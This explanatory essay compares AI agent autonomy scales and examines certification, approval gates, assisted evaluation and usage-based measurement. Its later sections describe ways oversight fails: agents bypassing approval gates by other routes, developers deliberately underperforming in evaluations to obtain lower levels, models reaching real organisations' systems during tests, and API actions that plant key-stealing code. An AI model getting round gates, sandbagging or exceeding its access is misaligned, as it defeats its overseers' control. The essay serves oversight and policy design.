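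In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang base their scale on the user's role. They write mainly for developers and illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent, changing only how control is divided between the agent and its user. The agent has a frontier model that can operate a computer's screen, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a desktop computer that it shares with its user. At every level, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

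At Level 1 the user is an operator, who breaks the request into steps and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user presses a key, or completes a line of code. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion, so the user keeps full control.

At Level 2, the user acts as a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. For example, the user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. If the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides what to do. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

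At Level 3, the agent is in charge of planning and doing the work, and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks the user which strands of research deserve a closer look and whether its sources seem reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may be unable to edit its output or take control of the work, in which case every change has to go through the agent.

The Level 4 user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, because something has failed, it needs a password or it is about to do something consequential. The user may specify beforehand which actions need approval. The essay illustrates the difference from Level 3 with an agent about to write a final report. A Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a Level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks only for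 approval.

At Level 5 the user is an observer. When the agent gets stuck, it keeps trying other approaches until one works. The user can't give it any input, and can only read its activity logs or shut it down entirely. A user who noticed that the agent had misread one dataset would have to either let the mistake stand or stop the whole project. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents are easier to justify in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

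Four questions, drawn from these descriptions, separate the levels:

1. Does the agent plan and carry out parts of the work by itself? If not, it is at Level 1.
2. Can the user take over the agent's work directly? If so, it is at Level 2.
3. Does the agent seek the user's views as well as permission? If so, it is at Level 3.
4. Does it ever need the user to approve something or to help it past an obstacle? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

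The imaginary agent convincingly illustrates one part of the claim that autonomy is a design choice, which is that a developer can hold a capable agent at a low level. It is harder to show that a developer can raise a weak agent to a high one. A developer could remove every request for help from a weak agent and call it Level 5. The agent would run, but it would probably produce a bad report on a request like this one. Feng and colleagues say only that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. The developer therefore chooses the level, but the agent's capability determines which choices are sensible.

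Level 4 has a complication of its own. The agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. An agent that wrongly treats deleting a customer database as routine will not stop to ask. Its developer designed it for Level 4, but in that moment its user has no more say than an observer. (Their proposals for autonomy certificates and for a test of how much help an agent needs both depend on telling such cases apart.)

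### Reavis: what a person has to approve

The six autonomy levels attributed to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, come from a blog post by its chief executive, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). The Alliance has no official autonomy standard for agents. Reavis invited comment on the levels and was openly unsure whether they were worth developing. They are meant for practical use. Reavis estimates, from industry surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy and decide case by case how much to allow.

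The levels differ in what a person has to approve. At Level 0 the AI can only inform people. At Level 1 it can act, but someone has to approve each action first, such as sending an email. At Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, and the AI might then make dozens of changes to a codebase without asking again.

At Level 3, the AI acts without approval within set boundaries. For example, it may be free to modify configuration files but not delete them, to work on development systems but not live ones, or to approve expenses of up to $1,000. It must stop and ask when it reaches a boundary. Reavis thinks that many organisations are heading for this level without realising it. At Level 4, people watch for anomalies and step in when they see one, rather than approving actions or narrow boundaries. A Level 5 system sets its own goals and may modify its own behaviour. Reavis considers this level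 unsuitable for any business today.

Reavis insists that software must enforce the boundaries. A policy that confines an agent to development systems is useless if the agent has the password to the live ones. Anyone with access to a company's systems can check whether an agent's credentials work where they shouldn't, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels depend partly on how the agent behaves towards its user.

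### One coding agent on all four scales

A coding agent of a kind familiar to many programmers plans its own work and edits a project's files freely, but asks before deploying new code (putting it into live use). Its user can interrupt it at any time.

| Scale | Best fit | Reason | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 4, expert | The AI leads and a person guides it | 2, because it works only when a person calls on it |
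| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most tasks but needs a person for the critical decision | A.4, because it does everything alone while it stays in development |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, approver | It contacts the user only about a consequential action | 3, because the user can pause and redirect it |
| Reavis | 3, conditional | It acts freely inside a boundary and asks at the edge | 1 for deployment, which needs approval every time |

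A law that applied "from Level 4" would cover this agent under only two of the four scales. A conversion table would not fix this, because a change in the agent can alter its level on one scale but not on another.

If the developer removed the check before deployment, the agent would move up to Level 4 on Reavis's scale, since people would only watch and intervene. It would hardly move on the scale of Morris and colleagues, where it was already leading the work.

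Suppose instead that the developer keeps every permission the same but switches to a much weaker model. Reavis's level would not change, and neither would Feng and colleagues', at least as designed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level could fall to A.2, because their definitions describe what a system can do. The user might also have to do so much of the work that Morris and colleagues' "collaborator" would become the better description.

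If the original agent edited a company's payroll records instead of test files, under the same rules about when it must ask, its level could stay the same on all four scales, even though a mistake could leave thousands of people unpaid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record the difference under efficacy. Reavis concedes that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk and suggests also considering the kind of action involved, so that moving money, for example, might call for extra controls at every level.

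Scales outside these four differ even more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several. On a scale of human oversight, a person approves the action at level 2, while at level 4 the AI acts first and informs the person afterwards. On a scale of task length, level 2 means several minutes of work and level 4 means a day's work. An agent that worked for a day and then waited for approval would be at level 2 on the first scale and level 4 on the second. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in transport, where a Level 3 car relies on a human as a fallback but a Level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not.

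### Whether the levels are in order

A threshold such as "Level 4 and above" makes sense only if each level involves more autonomy than the one below it. None of the four scales clearly meets this condition at every level.

Feng and colleagues say that users and agents communicate most often at Level 2. At Level 1 the agent mostly stays in the background. An auditor who took fewer messages as a sign of more autonomy would therefore wrongly rank Level 1 above Level 2.

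Their top two levels also leave a gap. Suppose the coding agent never asks for anything but still lets its user type in a correction halfway through. It fits neither Level 4, where the agent turns to its user for approval or help, nor Level 5, where the user can't give any input. A developer could therefore add a message box that nobody uses and argue that the agent is no longer at Level 5. The risk framework of Liu and colleagues, in which Level 5 alone makes an agent high-risk, could still catch such an agent through a separate score for human supervision, but a simpler rule without that score might not.

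Levels 1 and 2 of Reavis's scale are clearly ordered, because Level 2 replaces many approvals with one. Level 3 is less clearly above Level 2. A Level 2 agent with an approved plan to rewrite a company's entire codebase may run unsupervised for hours, while a Level 3 agent may only have permission to approve taxi receipts. Reavis accepts that narrow, well-enforced boundaries can make Level 3 quite safe. At Level 5, the scale switches from measuring supervision to measuring the ability to set goals. An agent that chose its own goals but needed approval for every action would therefore fully meet the definition of Level 1 while also meeting part of the definition of Level 5.

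Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale inherits J3016's problem with airport shuttles. An agent that does everything in one small niche can reach A.4, above an A.3 agent that does most of a much larger and harder job. Porter and colleagues object that the scale merges freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight. A system may need very little help and still have somebody watching it constantly, perhaps because the law requires it. Porter and colleagues score the two separately, in a framework with eight dimensions.

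Morris and colleagues define Level 2 by who starts the work and Level 4 by who leads it. A person can start a job and then let the AI lead it, so the coding agent fits both levels.

A scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent include in their compendium, avoids most of these problems by measuring only how much a person is involved. At its four levels, the system only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. Each step removes a specific human check, so the order is hard to dispute. The coding agent still fits two levels, because it edits files unless somebody stops it but deploys only with approval.

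### Whether two reviewers would agree

No published study appears to have tested whether different reviewers give the same agent the same level on any of these four scales, and the indirect evidence on whether they would agree is mixed. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to attach legal duties to the scales.

Porter and colleagues had 16 researchers and practitioners try their framework on systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools. After the first seven had used it, they rewrote the level descriptions and added examples. Four of the first seven found the process acceptably easy, as did all nine who used the revised version, though "some effort" counted as acceptable. Some still found it hard to choose between Levels 2 and 3 on certain dimensions. Porter and colleagues did not report how often two people scored the same system alike, so the trial shows that people can use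 the framework but not whether their scores agree. They suggest that a reviewer who can't decide between two levels might pick the higher one, to avoid underestimating the risk. A trigger based on these scores would then miss fewer systems that need precautions but flag more that don't.

Liu and colleagues, whose framework uses Feng and colleagues' scale, acknowledge that different users may reach different results, as their own examples suggest. They put most "autonomous agents" at Level 5, including customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently, but Lassiter and Bent, writing two months later, state that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Liu and colleagues also place self-driving cars at Level 5 in the riskiest case, on the grounds that a person only monitors them, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a Waymo car may ask for human help in unusual situations.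 On Feng and colleagues' wording, a car that can ask for help is at Level 4 at most if the remote staff who answer count as its users, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether they do.

For coding assistants, Liu and colleagues try to reduce the guesswork by describing four typical set-ups that users can compare with their own, from autocomplete to an agent connected to live systems. These examples probably help, but they combine autonomy with access. So the coding agent above might resemble the third set-up, which works through long tasks and may skip approvals, or the fourth, because it can reach live systems once someone approves.

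In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. Three language models sorted 1,535 written answers by majority vote into five levels: no AI, suggestions only, action that takes effect after a person signs off, action that a person may veto, and full automation. About three-quarters of the answers fell at the sign-off level or below. As a check, two researchers independently re-coded the answers of 67 developers. Their agreement with each other was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

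This result is probably due partly to the method. Choudhuri and colleagues used a fixed series of yes-or-no tests, starting with whether the developer refused AI altogether, and stopped at the first test that an answer met. Even so, about 8% of the answers fell between two levels. Tellis and colleagues had used a similar method for J3016. A series for agents could begin with whether anything takes effect before a person approves it.

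The figure doesn't carry over directly to agents, however. The coders only had to interpret what a developer had written, whereas someone reviewing an agent must first find out what it does. Choudhuri and colleagues also used a version of kappa that, on a five-level scale, counts a one-level disagreement only a sixteenth as much as a four-level one. That is sensible for a survey, where confusing neighbouring levels does little harm. But if a duty begins at Level 4, a reviewer who says 3 and a reviewer who says 4 disagree about whether it applies.

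## Declaring an agent's level and checking the claim before release

Reviewers can't agree on an agent's level until they have reliable facts about the agent, and most of those facts now come from its developer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed 30 widely used agents on the five-level scale that Feng had co-written. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked the developers for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. For 23 of the 30, they found no information about third-party testing.

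Most of these agents span several levels. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at Levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing an agent and at Level 5 once the finished agent starts by itself whenever a record changes. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. A declaration of "Level 3" would therefore mean little unless it also named the configuration.

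Researchers have proposed checking an agent's declared autonomy level by reading its code, having a third party certify it, or measuring how much help it needs.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues score agents by reading their code without running them. This costs little and avoids the risk that an agent will do damage during a test. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools, people and one another. They scored five attributes on three levels each. The table gives the number of applications at each level in brackets.

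| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools (2) | Any code the agent writes (8) |
| Environment | A sealed-off part of the computer, with further limits such as restricted internet access (1) | A sealed-off part of the computer (2) | The internet and the computer itself (7) |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed in advance (2) | Flexible, up to a limit (5) | No limit (3) |
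| Human involvement | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Much of the scoring depends on a few settings. For example, AutoGen has a human-input setting that can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which a reviewer can look up in seconds. Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. They agreed fairly well on human involvement (0.65) but poorly on actions (0.30). Developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, so a reviewer can't learn everything an application can do from AutoGen's settings.

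Even the setting for human input can mislead reviewers. An agent in "always" mode asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if its developer has also set an automatic reply. An application can also have one sub-agent that consults a person while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, this way. They scored Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so, although their scoring guide puts mixed arrangements in the middle. Reviewers would need a rule for combining sub-agents into a single score before they could rely on such scores.

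They also raise the question of how much control a human in the loop has. This can differ greatly between agents, and their three levels don't measure it. One agent might need approval after every mouse click, while another might need it only after trying several ways to find some information.

Code inspection can't show how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, how it will respond to its users or how its actions will change its surroundings over time. The language model is especially hard to assess this way because its behaviour isn't written in the code that runs the agent. If a developer's instructions tell the model to ask before deleting a file, for example, a reviewer can read the instruction but can't tell from it how reliably the model will follow it. If separate software blocks every deletion until someone approves it, which is called a "hard" approval gate, the reviewer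 can establish much more, because the block works whatever the model does.

Reviewers also need access to the code. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of their 30 agents were fully closed-source products, so a regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to inspect them. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and user interact, which their levels depend on.

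### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party should test an agent before issuing it an autonomy certificate. The certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which the agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and setting. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before deciding how to work with the agent.

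The developer would give the certificate issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which set out what has to be true for a system to be safe, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent behaved as the case claimed, the issuer would grant the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

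For example, an autonomy case for a Level 4 purchasing agent might claim that the agent always gets approval before it pays anyone. The evidence could include the code of the payment gate, records of test purchases and a list of the accounts the agent can reach. The case would apply only to the payment system with this gate, because the agent might be able to pay through another system without triggering the gate.

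Testing cannot easily prove the "no higher" part of the claim. Suppose the purchasing agent has no hard gate and relies on its model to request approval before paying. The issuer gives it 300 opportunities to pay without approval, and it requests approval every time. An agent that failed to do so 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the issuer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If customers' agents made 10,000 payments a day in total, a rate just under that would mean almost 100 unapproved payments a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A hard gate avoids most of this uncertainty, so an issuer has good reason to require one wherever a certificate depends on approval.

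### How often a certificate would lapse

A certificate covers a particular agent in a particular setting, so a change to either can invalidate it. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask for approval. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though the issuer might speed it up for minor changes.

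Models alone change often enough to make renewal burdensome. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and by September Anthropic was also reporting on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. A developer that moved its agent from each of these models to the next would have needed two renewals within months, not counting any for changes to instructions or tools.

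Customers also change agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied let the user choose among models from different providers, and that 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools. An agent with three models and ten optional tools has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible configurations, more than any issuer could test. If any change to the tested configuration ended the certificate, connecting a calendar would be enough to end it, and many customers would do that on their first day.

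Rechecking agents at fixed intervals is more manageable but can miss changes between checks. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies on its security registry display a trustmark for AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Certification includes simulated attacks every quarter. AIUC-1 doesn't certify autonomy levels, but an autonomy certificate on the same schedule could be wrong for almost three months after a change.

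*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) suggests a more selective approach that separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A careful test of last month's agent remains a valid record of how that agent behaved, but it may not apply to this month's agent. Shajari would record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, so that a change triggers a review of only the evidence it affects. For example, a new payment tool would trigger a review of the tests of a payment gate, but a new calendar tool might not.

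Shajari also points out that some agents now rewrite their own instructions, skills and memory while in use, so an agent can drift away from the tested version even if its developer releases nothing new. Test evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same. For example, a crash may take a trading agent outside the calm markets in which it was tested. Shajari's system would respond by reducing what the agent may do, perhaps by requiring approval for each trade. So far, Shajari has tried this only in a simulated trading system.

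A more modest solution is to certify a range of configurations and have software enforce it. The certificate might list two models and 15 tools. With any other model or tool, the agent would not start, or would ask for approval before every action. The issuer would still have to test combinations that might interact badly, but a customer could no longer invalidate the certificate by accident. Developers would probably dislike the restriction, since easy connection to new tools is a selling point.

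### Assisted evaluation

An issuer still needs a way to find an agent's level. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, as Lassiter and Bent observe. Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with a human or AI user on standby. The aim is to find the least user involvement with which the agent reaches a chosen success rate, *T*. They sketch the procedure as follows:

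1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who does what a Level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user also gives the advice and feedback typical of Level 3, and so on down the scale. The user keeps a record of all the help given.
3. Once the agent reaches *T*, the evaluators compare the record with the descriptions of the levels and assign the one that fits.

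An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

This example uses invented figures to show what the procedure measures. Three agents each process 100 invoices, every invoice requires a payment, and *T* is 80%.

- The gated agent is capable, but software prevents it from paying without approval.
- The weak agent makes many mistakes, and its developer has released it with no supervision at all.
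- The skippable agent is as capable as the gated one and also asks before paying, but its customers can turn the permission prompts off.

| Agent | No user | User approves or rejects | User also advises | User also shares the work | Level from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0% | 92% | Not needed | Not needed | 4 |
| Weak | 40% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 2 |
| Skippable, prompts on | 0% | 92% | Not needed | Not needed | 4 |
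| Skippable, prompts off | 90% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | 5 |

The weak agent gets the lowest level, although in actual use it would process 60 of every 100 invoices wrongly with nobody supervising it. The gated agent gets Level 4, although a person approves every payment. A rule that required extra safeguards at Level 4 and above would apply to the gated agent but not the weak one.

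An agent can fail to finish a task alone because it has to wait for permission (a gated agent) or because it isn't good enough (a weak agent). Assisted evaluation records both as a need for user involvement, but only the gated agent's need means that a person has control over what it does.

The choice of threshold can also distort an agent's level. If the evaluators raised *T* to 95%, the gated agent would no longer pass with approvals alone and would drop to Level 3 or below, with no change in how anyone supervises it. If they lowered *T* to 40%, the weak agent would jump from Level 2 to Level 5. Requiring better performance can therefore lower an agent's level, possibly below the one that triggers a safeguard. A developer that wanted a low level could even submit an agent it had made to perform badly.

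The procedure can also assign too high a level to a capable agent that asks permission for everything. Feng and colleagues say elsewhere in their essay that such an agent has a low level of autonomy. But the Level 4 round includes approving actions, so an agent that needs approval for each mouse click could pass that round and receive the second-highest level. Evaluators would have to consider how often the agent asked as well as what kind of help it needed.

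As released, the weak agent has no way to receive help. The evaluators would have to add one to run the later rounds, and would then be testing an agent that no customer has. Without this change, the agent would never reach *T*, and the procedure doesn't assign a level to an agent that fails every round.

Other autonomy measures also rate how well an agent completes tasks, which is poor evidence of whether anyone is supervising it. One score in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) runs from 1, "Did Not Complete", to 5, "Autonomous Completion". An agent that ruined a task without consulting anyone would presumably score 1, the same as a very dependent agent. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) equates an agent's autonomy level with the most complex tasks it completes at or above a set success rate, and calls this a capability boundary.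 Such measures suit a company that wants to know which jobs it can delegate.

### Separating ability from oversight

One fix is to keep the test but treat its result as the highest level at which the agent should run. This fits Feng and colleagues' description of a certificate as a maximum. The weak agent's result suggests that it shouldn't run above Level 2 on invoices, because it needs that much help to process them properly. Its developer has released it at Level 5, so an issuer that compared the two levels would rightly refuse a certificate. But a good result isn't enough to justify unsupervised use. The skippable agent processes 90% of invoices correctly on its own, and one of the other 10% could be a payment of $1 million to a fraudster.

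Another fix is to report ability and oversight as separate numbers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task. This is the share it completes alone when *k* is zero, and the share it completes with approvals always available when *k* has no limit.

They count an intervention whenever an action breaks a security policy and would therefore need approval. To measure oversight, evaluators could instead count the approvals the agent actually waits for. The gated agent would then score 0% with no approvals and 92% with unlimited approvals, which would show that it depends on permission. The weak agent would score 40% in both cases because it never asks for approval.

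A count of approvals can understate how carefully a user supervises an agent. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten jobs for an agent, each of which needs permission because the email might contain an attacker's instructions. The user can approve the jobs one at a time, or confirm once that the email is trustworthy and let the agent do all ten. A user who confirms once may check the email more carefully than they would check ten separate requests.

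Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that plans its work to avoid unnecessary requests. On one set of tasks, it cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. They counted interventions only on tasks the agent completed successfully, and assumed that a person would approve every request on those tasks. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but a regulator would also want to know what happened on the failed tasks.

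*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI in chemistry, offers a measure that leaves success out altogether. It divides the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions:

*R* = *N*(gates) / *N*(decisions)

If each of the 100 payments counts as one consequential decision, the gated agent scores 100/100 = 1 and the weak agent scores 0. The skippable agent also scores 0, even with its prompts on, because prompts that customers can turn off are not mandatory. This scoring is stricter and more useful than a test that rates the skippable agent Level 4 or Level 5 depending on the setting.

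The ratio is easy to manipulate, however, because somebody has to decide which decisions are consequential. An agent might have gates on nine minor choices, such as the format of a report, but none on the payment that follows. It would score 0.9 if all ten decisions counted. Evaluators would do better to list the actions that could cause serious harm and check that each has a gate. (*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do.)

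An agent's level also should not depend on which tasks the evaluators pick. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for people and agents working together, excludes any scenario that an agent with the same information and tools could complete identically without a person. This makes sense for studying collaboration, but if evaluators used only the remaining tasks to assign levels, hardly any agent could reach Level 5. Tasks that needed no human input would instead push capable agents towards Level 5.

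Evaluators could learn more about control by refusing the agent's requests. In an assisted evaluation, the standby user helps the agent succeed. A test of oversight should also include a user who says no, one who doesn't answer for an hour and one who tries to stop the agent halfway through. If the payment still goes through, the gate has failed, however many tasks the agent completes. This test would expose an AutoGen agent that carries on after a delay, and show whether a refused agent looks for another way to make the payment.

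### When the declared setting is false

Certificates and autonomy cases both depend on an accurate description of where the agent runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The September assessment added a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

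Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the test environments. Neither company knew about the live connection until July, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The fourth had happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that was not of this kind. There, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the model had internet access because the testers had deliberately given it.)

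The false statement appeared in instructions to a model, not in an application for a certificate. Nobody appears to have intended to deceive anyone, which makes the case more worrying for certification. If Anthropic had written an autonomy case for these tests, it would have described them in good faith as closed simulations, the kind of setting where Feng and colleagues find Level 5 easiest to justify. An issuer that accepted the description could have approved the highest level of autonomy for a system with access to the real world.

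Reading the agent's code would probably not have revealed the error, because the fault was in the agent's environment. Involving a second company didn't prevent the error. A direct test of the connection could have found it, for instance by trying to reach an outside website from each machine the agent could use. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

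Settings can also change after an accurate check. For example, an administrator may open a connection for maintenance and forget to close it. An issuer should therefore ask for controls that keep checking, such as an alarm that stops the agent when it contacts an unapproved address. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, similarly argues for monitoring autonomy itself. Developers can adjust an agent during testing until its autonomy falls within a chosen range, but they can't guarantee that it will stay there on new tasks.

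### What a reviewer can verify before release

Facts about access and enforcement are the easiest to check, because a reviewer can read the relevant code, attempt the forbidden action and compare the results. Predictions about the model's behaviour are harder to check, and no test of the agent can check predictions about people.

| Claim | Can a reviewer verify it before release? | Method or obstacle |
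|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make a payment without approval | Yes, if there is a hard gate | Refuse approval, or don't answer, and see whether the payment happens |
| The agent can use only the listed tools and accounts | Yes, for the tested configuration | Inspect its credentials and try to use others |
| The agent has no internet access | Yes, at the time of the test | Try to connect from every machine it can reach |
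| Customers can't turn approvals off | Yes | Try to change the settings as a customer and as an administrator |
| A user can stop the agent | Yes, for the tested tasks | Stop it at several points, including halfway through an action |
| The model will ask whenever an action is consequential | Only partly | Tests can limit the likely failure rate but can't rule out failures |
| Customers won't connect riskier tools | No, unless software prevents it | Customers make this choice after release |
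| A person will read each request before approving it | No | This depends on the person, the workload and the number of requests |

Even verifiable claims need precise wording. An approval step for payments gives little protection if the agent can bypass it by logging in to the company's bank through a browser, so the reviewer has to test every route to the same result. The reviewer also needs to know who can grant approval, because a second agent that approves payments automatically would satisfy the claim without involving a person.

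A developer's instructions to supervise the agent don't show that anyone will, as with design intent in driving. A customer with 400 requests a day may approve them all without reading them, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem for Level 4 agents. Trials with prospective users could give an early indication, but people may be more careful when they know someone is studying them and the agent is new. A certificate could accurately state that the agent waits for approval before every payment, but not that a person will review every payment.

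## Measuring autonomy from how agents are used

Nobody can verify before an agent's release that people will supervise it, but the company that runs it can check afterwards what those people did. The most detailed check of this kind so far appears to be Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic treats autonomy as something the model, the user and the product shape together in a deployment, and concludes that tests before release can't fully capture it.

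Anthropic used data from two sources. The first was Claude Code, its own coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the whole product, it can follow an entire session and see when the agent stopped, when it asked a question and when the user interrupted. To find out why work stopped, Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The second source was its public API, the interface through which thousands of customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) and studied each in isolation. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the records, so Anthropic's model, Claude, classified them.

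### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

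The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because better models alone could also produce a steady increase if users switched to them gradually.

Turn length can change even if supervision doesn't. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in this mode, even if the user checked the work no more than before. A main agent can also shorten a turn by running subagents in parallel. Ten subagents can do 50 minutes of work in a five-minute turn.

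Long turns don't always mean high autonomy, either. In 17% of the interruptions, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, so some long turns probably come from an agent that is stuck. A user might also supervise a 45-minute turn closely by reading the agent's output as it appears.

### Users who approve less but interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

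Experienced users supervise the agent less if oversight is measured by approvals, but more if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may well be right, but longer turns could produce the same pattern. Suppose a user interrupts about once every 20 minutes of the agent's work. If each turn lasts one minute, the user interrupts about 5% of turns. If turns become twice as long, the figure rises to almost 10%, although the user is watching no more closely. A rate per minute or per action would be a fairer comparison. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approvals.

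An interruption rate is hard to interpret even with a better denominator. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, which clearly counts as oversight, but 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. If an agent made no mistakes, a user who watched every step might interrupt it no more often than one who wasn't watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have had less to correct, been checking less, or both.

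On complex tasks, Claude also stops on its own more often than users interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the sample of completed turns, 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation before an action. On Feng and colleagues' scale, offering a choice is typical of Level 3 and asking for approval is typical of Level 4, so a single session can span both levels. The number of questions doesn't measure their quality, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

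### A model's scores for risk and autonomy

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. The table shows the clusters it gave as examples of high autonomy or high risk.

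| Cluster of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests that disguise the theft of passwords as ordinary development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
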